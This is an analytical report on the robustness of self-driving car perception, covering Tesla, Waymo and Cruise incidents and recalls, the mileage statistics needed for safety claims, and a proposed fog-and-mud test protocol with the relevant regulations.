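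The warning's design may have contributed to the problem. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Tesla estimated that a later update to the monitoring software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects it hasn't learned of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. The agency has moved the case to a more detailed stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that it considers potentially related. It had apparently reached no conclusion by late 2026.

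The missing radar may have contributed to the crashes, and one of the Tesla documents that NHTSA wants explained is titled "Radar Saves Us". But nine crashes without a comparison group can't show how many radar would have prevented, and radar has its own difficulty with stationary vehicles.

Nine crashes don't give a crash rate either. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, and for the distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. To estimate the risk in fog, NHTSA would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog.

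In its request dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more. On the same day, the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

In October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, so nobody can yet count the crash as a perception failure.

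### Recalls of driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, and they carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras. When Waymo finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA, so the descriptions of causes below come largely from the company.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). The failure was in the car's response. Its perception worked at least well enough to find the hazard, which a benchmark for detecting floodwater would have scored as a success.

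Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes, because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report doesn't say how many cars made each error.

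Waymo had updated all its driverless cars by the end of June, but eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed in October and November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The resulting recall covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

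The other recall announced with it involves a failure to use earlier information. In May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The officer's instruction still applied, but the car no longer acted on it. The Uber software similarly discarded a pedestrian's tracking history, whereas most of the production cars tested by Wang and colleagues kept a road sign in memory after it left view.

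A Cruise robotaxi crash is clearer evidence of a perception failure. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and recalled 950 vehicles. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that a camera had recorded the woman's legs but that the software had not classified or tracked her.

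Regulators haven't established a cause in every case. NHTSA has been investigating since January 2026 why a Waymo car struck a child near a school (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

### Attacks outside research

No publicly documented crash outside a research project appears to have resulted from an adversarial sticker on a sign or a spoofing laser aimed at a car. In 2023, however, activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited the cars' response to what their sensors detected, rather than an error in perception. The tactic was crude, which fits the argument by Gilmer and colleagues that a real attacker will usually choose the simplest method that works.

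The absence of reports is reasonable evidence that such attacks are not both common and highly destructive, but weaker evidence that they never happen. A laser leaves nothing on the road, and the scattered points it produces might remain only in the company's logs. If each successful attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) that 28 attacks produced no report.

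Even if nobody had ever attacked the cars, that would tell us little about how vulnerable they are, because people with the necessary skill may have had no reason to try.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo claims that its cars do better than comparable human drivers (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares their crash rates with human rates derived from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

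Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. The researchers work for Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

There is reason to be cautious about studies written by companies, since outsiders can't check most of the driving data. The average human crash rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating it doesn't mean beating a sober driver in a new car. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with recent car models, which reduced its advantage only slightly. Police records, however, make human drivers look safer than they are, because they miss many minor crashes.

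The published reductions in injuries are large enough that these biases probably don't account for them. But Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected that the fleets have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths, and his objection still holds for the 56.7 million miles in the study by Kusano and colleagues.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of λ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The chance of driving *N* miles without a death is e^(−λ*N*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

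$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If its true rate were higher, the chance of driving that far without a death would be less than 5%. At the same confidence level, 56.7 million miles without a death would only show that the rate is no higher than 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average.

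One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human average to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

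Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 1.7 years. Mileage is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and the assumptions behind the formula matter more.

One assumption is that failures are independent, but cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. The 13 construction-zone events in Waymo's recall report happened on three dates: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If failures come in groups averaging 4.3, a record with no failures limits the rate of groups to 3/*N*, but it limits the rate of individual failures only to about 13/*N*.

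### Rare fog in a good average

The formula's bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. The table shows what 100 million miles without a death would establish if, for illustration, 5% of those miles were in rain and 0.1% in dense fog.

| Condition | Miles | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 100,000,000 | 3 |
| Rain | 5,000,000 | 60 |
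| Dense fog | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Under attack | 0 | none |

The fleet would have to drive 275 billion miles in total to bring the bound for dense fog down to 1.09. The comparison is demanding because human drivers also do worse in fog than on average, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

Such a record can easily hide a serious weakness, even if the published average is correct. Suppose the cars kill people in dense fog at 100 times the average human rate. In 100,000 foggy miles, we would expect 0.11 deaths, so there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. If the same cars are 80% safer than the average human in all other conditions, they are still about 70% safer overall.

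Operators can also keep their cars out of difficult conditions. Waymo's interim remedy after the San Antonio flood was to restrict driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This probably makes the fleet safer, but the fleet also collects less evidence about floods. A company can't rely on miles driven under such a restriction to justify lifting it.

The frequency of attacks, unlike that of fog, can change suddenly. The share of miles driven in fog in a city is fairly stable from year to year, but a published method or a new motive could lead many people to try an attack that nobody has tried before.

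### New software, old miles

All these calculations assume that the fleet's software stays the same, but companies update it repeatedly. If 100 million miles without a death are spread evenly over ten releases, the current release has driven only 10 million of them. Based on those miles alone, the upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles instead of 3. Pooling all the miles is justified only if the updates left the risk unchanged or lowered it, and the company has to show that they did.

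Waymo's school bus recall shows how an update can break this assumption. Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. The sensors worked normally, and the fault was in prediction and planning. Millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it, because it appeared only with the new release.

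Waymo finished installing a fix for robotaxis running school bus stop signs on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after that date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The later incidents may have a different cause. Until the inquiry establishes this, it is unclear whether mileage from before and after the fix reflects the same risk.

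## What evaluation would support a claim of real-world robustness?

Fleets drive too few miles in dense fog to show how well their cars handle it, and normal driving doesn't test a car against attacks unless someone attempts one. Testers therefore have to create these hazards deliberately. They also have to decide before testing what they want to claim and which result would refute it, because afterwards they could explain away almost any crash.

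The protocol below uses one hazard throughout, a stopped lorry in fog ahead of a car with mud on part of its front camera. The numerical limits are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

### A claim that a test can refute

To be testable, a claim such as "robust in fog" has to specify the conditions and a maximum failure rate. For example, it could state that the car hits a stationary lorry in its lane in fewer than 1% of approaches on a dry motorway by day, at up to 80 km/h, with visibility of at least 100 m and up to a quarter of the front camera's view blocked. These conditions are part of the car's operational design domain. If visibility drops to 60 m, the claim no longer applies, and the car has to detect that it has left the domain and respond, for instance by stopping somewhere safe.

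The 1% is a rate per encounter with this hazard, not per drive. If a car met such a lorry once every million kilometres, it would hit one every 100 million kilometres. This encounter rate is only an example, and a company would have to measure the real one before using the result to judge overall safety.

At 80 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² takes 49 m, and half a second of delay in the software and brakes adds 11 m. The car therefore has to confirm the lorry from about 60 m away. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the LiDAR echo from that distance has 2.7% of its clear-weather power, according to the fog model by Hahner and colleagues. The camera image retains about 17% of the lorry's contrast, and the mud may cover the part of the image where the lorry appears. Radar gets through the fog, but a stopped lorry is still hard to distinguish from a road sign in radar data.

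If the car slows to 50 km/h, it needs 26 m to stop, and at that distance the LiDAR echo keeps 21% of its power, nearly eight times as much as at the longer stopping distance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists such speed reductions among the "control strategies" a system may use. Testers should therefore let the car choose its own speed, but they should also record it, because a car that drives very slowly in every thin mist would pass easily and might cause a rear-end collision.

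### Natural hazards and attackers

Testers should vary fog and mud together as well as separately. The car might detect the lorry by LiDAR when only the camera is dirty and by camera when the fog is thin, but miss it when both sensors are impaired. Four fog densities, four blockages and three speeds give 48 combinations. The EU regulation distinguishes critical scenarios, which include heavy rain and glare, from failure scenarios, in which a component fails. A muddy camera in fog could count as both, so a manufacturer that tests the two categories separately might never test the combination.

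Evaluating robustness to an attacker requires a separate threat model. In this example, the attacker wants the car to hit the lorry, knows the car's LiDAR and detector, and can aim a laser at the car from the roadside but can't edit its data. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, divide an attack's feasibility into reproducibility (whether an analyst can repeat it from the published description or code) and applicability (whether a malicious person could carry it out in a real environment). An attack that deletes arbitrary points from a stored scan may be easy to reproduce but hard to apply.

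The simulated attacker should have only the abilities that someone has measured on the car's model of LiDAR. For some sensors, Sato and colleagues have published how often a spoofer removes an object at each distance while the car is moving. If nobody has measured an attack on the car's model, the testers must do so or list the attack as untested.

Tests in clear air could also understate the danger in fog, although the evidence here is only a calculation. The LiDAR's light crosses the fog twice, to the lorry and back, while light from an attacker standing beside the lorry crosses it once. At 60 m and a visibility of 100 m, the attacker's light keeps 17% of its power and the LiDAR's light keeps 2.7%, so the false signal is six times as strong relative to the echo as it is in clear air.

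### The whole approach and an adapting attacker

At 80 km/h and ten scans a second, a car moves 2.2 m between scans. If its sensors first pick up the lorry at 80 m, the system has nine scans to detect it before the 60 m point, and a correct detection at 40 m is too late. The test has to include the whole sequence, with camera, LiDAR and radar running together and the normal computing delays.

The disturbance must also be consistent across sensors and from frame to frame. All three sensors need the same fog, and the mud has to stay in the same place on the lens. If a tool draws a new random blockage for every frame, the lorry keeps reappearing, which makes it easier to track than it would be with real mud.

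When the car has a defence, testers should design attacks against that defence. Sato and colleagues suggested that a car could slow down when its LiDAR returns an unusual cloud of scattered points. An attacker who knows about this alarm will look for the attack *a* that solves

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\text{collision} \mid a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{alarm} \mid a) \le \tau$$

where 𝒜 contains the attacks that measurements show to be possible, and τ is the risk of detection he accepts. He might, for example, remove only as many points as it takes to delay confirmation of the lorry until 50 m. Testers also need to run the opposite attack, which sets off the alarm on purpose to stop the car in traffic.

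Fog makes this defence harder to tune, because fog itself produces scattered points. A sensitive alarm will go off in ordinary fog, but making it less sensitive lets an attacker do more without triggering it.

Old attacks are a poor test of a new defence. The XT32's pulse fingerprint, for example, held up well against removal attacks until researchers designed one specifically for it. Testers should tune their attacks with the defence switched on and report how many they tried, since 100 failed attempts are much weaker evidence of robustness than 10,000.

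### A pass criterion and its price

The main outcome is whether the car touches the lorry. Testers should also repeat each approach without the lorry and count how often the car brakes hard, because a car that stops for every patch of fog would otherwise score perfectly.

Suppose the true chance of a collision is *p* in each of *n* independent approaches. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance is below *p*, a test without collisions needs

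$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This is the exact form of the 3/*N* rule for fleet mileage.

| Claimed collision rate | Approaches needed with no collisions | Approaches needed if one collision is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The pass criterion for the example is therefore no collisions in 299 approaches. A car has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. If its true collision rate is 0.5%, it passes only 22% of the time, and at 0.1% it passes 74%. The testers must also fix in advance how many times the car may attempt the test. A car with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

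The 299 approaches should be drawn at random from the conditions in the claim, since repeating one approach 299 times only shows that the car handles that approach. Even then, the result is an average. If the car hits the lorry 20% of the time in the hardest of the 48 combinations and never in the others, its overall rate is 0.4%, so the claim of a rate below 1% is true and the car has a 29% chance of passing the test. To claim a rate below 1% in the hardest combination, testers need 299 approaches in that combination alone.

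### From recordings to a closed track

Testers can begin with cheap methods and fix most failures before they hire a track. The times below assume that each approach lasts 20 seconds and that resetting the track takes about ten minutes.

| Level | What it can show | What it can't show | Time for 299 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Whether the system still confirms the lorry by 60 m | What happens after the car brakes or steers | 100 minutes of playback |
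| Simulation | Whether the simulated car stops | Whether real sensors would give the same data | 100 minutes on one computer at normal speed |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Whether the car's own computer responds in time | Faults in real lenses, lasers or brakes | 100 minutes on one test bench |
| Closed track | Whether the whole car stops | Other traffic and rare natural conditions | About 50 hours |

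At the first level, testers add fog and a blocked patch to recordings of a real lorry. This quickly exposes a detector that fails badly. However, in the study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, scores on recordings correlated only moderately with road failures. In simulation, the car can brake and testers can run thousands of approaches to the lorry, though building and checking the virtual sensors may cost far more than running them.

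In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator sends sensor data to the computer that will go into the car. The test has to run in real time, and it can show, for example, that software that confirms a lorry at 62 m on a fast workstation only does so at 55 m on the car's own processor.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, real driving and two methods in between. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical vehicle moves while part of its surroundings remains virtual, so the test leaves out real sensor noise and changes in lighting. Mixed reality adds virtual obstacles to real sensor data. The study used a small-scale vehicle with a camera and LiDAR, and it stresses the value of keeping real sensor data. Testing the lorry case in mixed reality would avoid a dangerous crash, but the virtual lorry would need the right amount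 of fog in front of it.

On the track, a soft target replaces the lorry and should reflect laser light and radar much as a lorry does. The approaches without a lorry take roughly another 50 hours. Artificial fog is easier to schedule than natural fog, but its droplets may scatter LiDAR light differently, so testers should measure its effect on each sensor instead of reporting visibility alone. If testers add fog digitally to the live data, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their disturbances, the test depends on the same fog model as the simulation.

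### Checking the simulator

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real tests the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) treats it as a research field of its own. Part of the gap comes from the sensors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that some simulators built for speed use an idealised pinhole camera, while real measurements contain noise from heat, rounding and interference.

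LiDAR simulators usually trace each laser beam through a virtual scene. According to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), the LiDAR model in the CARLA simulator also weakens the signal and drops some points. Some simulators from aerial and satellite mapping trace many smaller rays inside each beam. This detail matters in fog, where one pulse can return several echoes.

*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) uses a simple check, comparing how many points real and simulated sensors return at each distance. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. The back of a lorry, 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, should return about 340 points at 30 m and 85 at 60 m in clear air. If the simulator returns 150 at 60 m, its beam layout is wrong. But matching the clear-air counts doesn't validate the fog model. Even a matching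 count in fog wouldn't be enough, because the points could be in mid-air rather than on the lorry.

Another check compares how the car drives. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tests a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes from millions of small, blurred blobs. The researchers replayed 50 clips in which a car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in, over average distances of 110 m and 180 m. They measured how far the simulated path drifted from the real one, using either the perception results from the real drive or those from perception software running on simulated sensor data. The drift differed little between the two, which is good evidence that the simulated sensor data is realistic enough for these manoeuvres. The test doesn't show that the simulator would reproduce a late detection in fog, and an average drift can hide one.

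For the lorry, the most useful quantity to compare is the distance at which the system confirms it. If the simulator puts this 5 m too far out, a simulated car that stops just short of the lorry corresponds to a real one that hits it at

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 5\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 5\ \text{m}} \approx 7.1\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 25 km/h. Testers should drive some real approaches in fog, rebuild them in the simulator, and compare the points on the lorry, the confirmation distance and the final gap. They should keep back some of the real approaches while tuning the simulator, since otherwise it may only reproduce the runs that they used to adjust it.

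ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026) is a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in open and closed loop. It excludes validation of individual simulation models, so a manufacturer would still need separate evidence that its fog model is accurate.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Most simulated approaches in ordinary weather end safely and reveal little. Importance sampling generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this. If *f*(*x*) is the real probability of condition *x* and *g*(*x*) the probability with which the simulator draws it, the estimated collision rate is

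$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where *I* is 1 if run *i* ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped lorry involves both fog and a muddy camera, and the car hits the lorry in 20% of these and in no others. The true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per encounter. With ordinary random sampling, it takes about 500,000 runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the simulator includes this combination in half the runs, and each collision is counted as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, about 900 runs give the same precision. On one hardware test bench, this cuts the testing time from 116 days to five hours.

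The reduction in test runs depends on knowing how common the hazard is. If fog and mud actually coincide in 1 of 200 encounters, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. The method also works well only if the testers have correctly guessed which conditions cause failures. Suppose the car also hits the lorry in 1 of 10,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because of an unusual trailer. That raises the true rate from 0.0002 to 0.0003, but the 900 runs include only 450 ordinary encounters and would have only a 4% chance of revealing the problem. If one such collision did occur, it would count as almost 2 collisions and distort the estimate.

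Importance sampling also cannot give an attack rate, because nobody knows the probability distribution *f* for the behavior of people who might aim a laser at a car. Testers should instead report the probability of a collision given the worst attack they found.

### What outsiders can repeat

To reproduce a result on the lorry, another group needs the software version, sensor models, fog measurements, random settings and the rule for counting a collision. Hamon and Junklewitz point out that published attacks often can't be repeated as described because code is incomplete or the original model weights are missing. Wang's group faced this problem with its sign attacks.

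Closed commercial systems are even harder to evaluate. A researcher who rents a car may see only the dashboard and the car's movements, so she can't tell whether the system missed a lorry, detected it but discarded the detection, or confirmed it too late. She can't run 10,000 attacks on the detector to find the most effective one. An update may replace the software halfway through the test, and driverless taxis generally aren't for sale. If she finds no successful attack, that may only be because her access was limited.

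Manufacturers could give an independent laboratory the exact software and full logs under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory could publish the pass criterion, the results and the limits of its search, but send working attacks only to the manufacturer. For the lorry, it might report no collisions in 299 approaches, which puts the collision rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and add that it did not test at night, in snow, or with unusually shaped trailers or later software versions.

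### What the rules ask for

No current rule prescribes this protocol, but most of its parts have a counterpart in a standard or regulation.

| Document | Status | Bearing on the lorry test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Search for conditions, such as fog, in which equipment works as built but is still unsafe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Safety requirements and evidence for the AI components and their training data |
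| UL 4600 | American standard, third edition 2023 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | International standard, 2021 | Rating of attacks by feasibility and impact |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | Approval of the manufacturer's cybersecurity management and the vehicle's protection |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021, with speeds up to 130 km/h since 2023 | Track tests for automated lane keeping, including a stationary car in the lane |
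| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Approval of fully automated vehicles in set uses, including evidence on critical and failure scenarios |

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they leave the manufacturer to set and justify most numerical limits. UN Regulation 157 comes closest to the lorry test. It also requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensing range, but it doesn't require 299 approaches in fog.

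The new UN rules cover automated driving more broadly, in two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation, which twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for on 24 June 2026 (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Each party still decides whether to adopt it nationally (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The other text, UN Regulation 185, could take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

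These rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. To apply that standard to collisions with lorries in fog, for example, a tester would first have to establish how often competent human drivers have them.

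The rules do address how completely the tests cover the operational design domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require manufacturers to state their coverage metrics and targets, and assessors to judge virtual, track and road tests together. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, and its claim that mileage isn't evidence goes further than the paragraphs it quotes. "Reasonable coverage" is still open to interpretation. The official guidance is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

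EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. If an authority compares only the overall averages, good performance in clear weather could offset a serious weakness in fog. Running the 299 approaches in the hardest combination would reveal that weakness.

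The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, including against adversarial examples, but it doesn't apply those requirements directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law. Instead, the EU has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore can't cite an AI Act test as evidence of robustness, because the detailed requirements have to come from vehicle regulation.

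### Small benchmarks as a first filter

Small benchmarks are quick to run and can spare testers many 50-hour track tests. Suppose 10 of 100 new training methods would help a real car. If a small benchmark rejects 80 of the 90 useless methods and one of the 10 useful ones, 19 remain. Testing those on a track takes 950 hours, compared with 5,000 for all 100.

Screening methods on CIFAR-10 first is worthwhile only if it rarely rejects useful ones, and nobody has measured how often it does. Researchers could measure this by running the driving tests on a few randomly chosen rejects. The screening also applies only to methods that change how a network learns or processes an image. CIFAR-10 can't test a LiDAR fingerprint, a tracker's memory or the decision to slow down in fog, so those defences have to be tested on driving data from the start.
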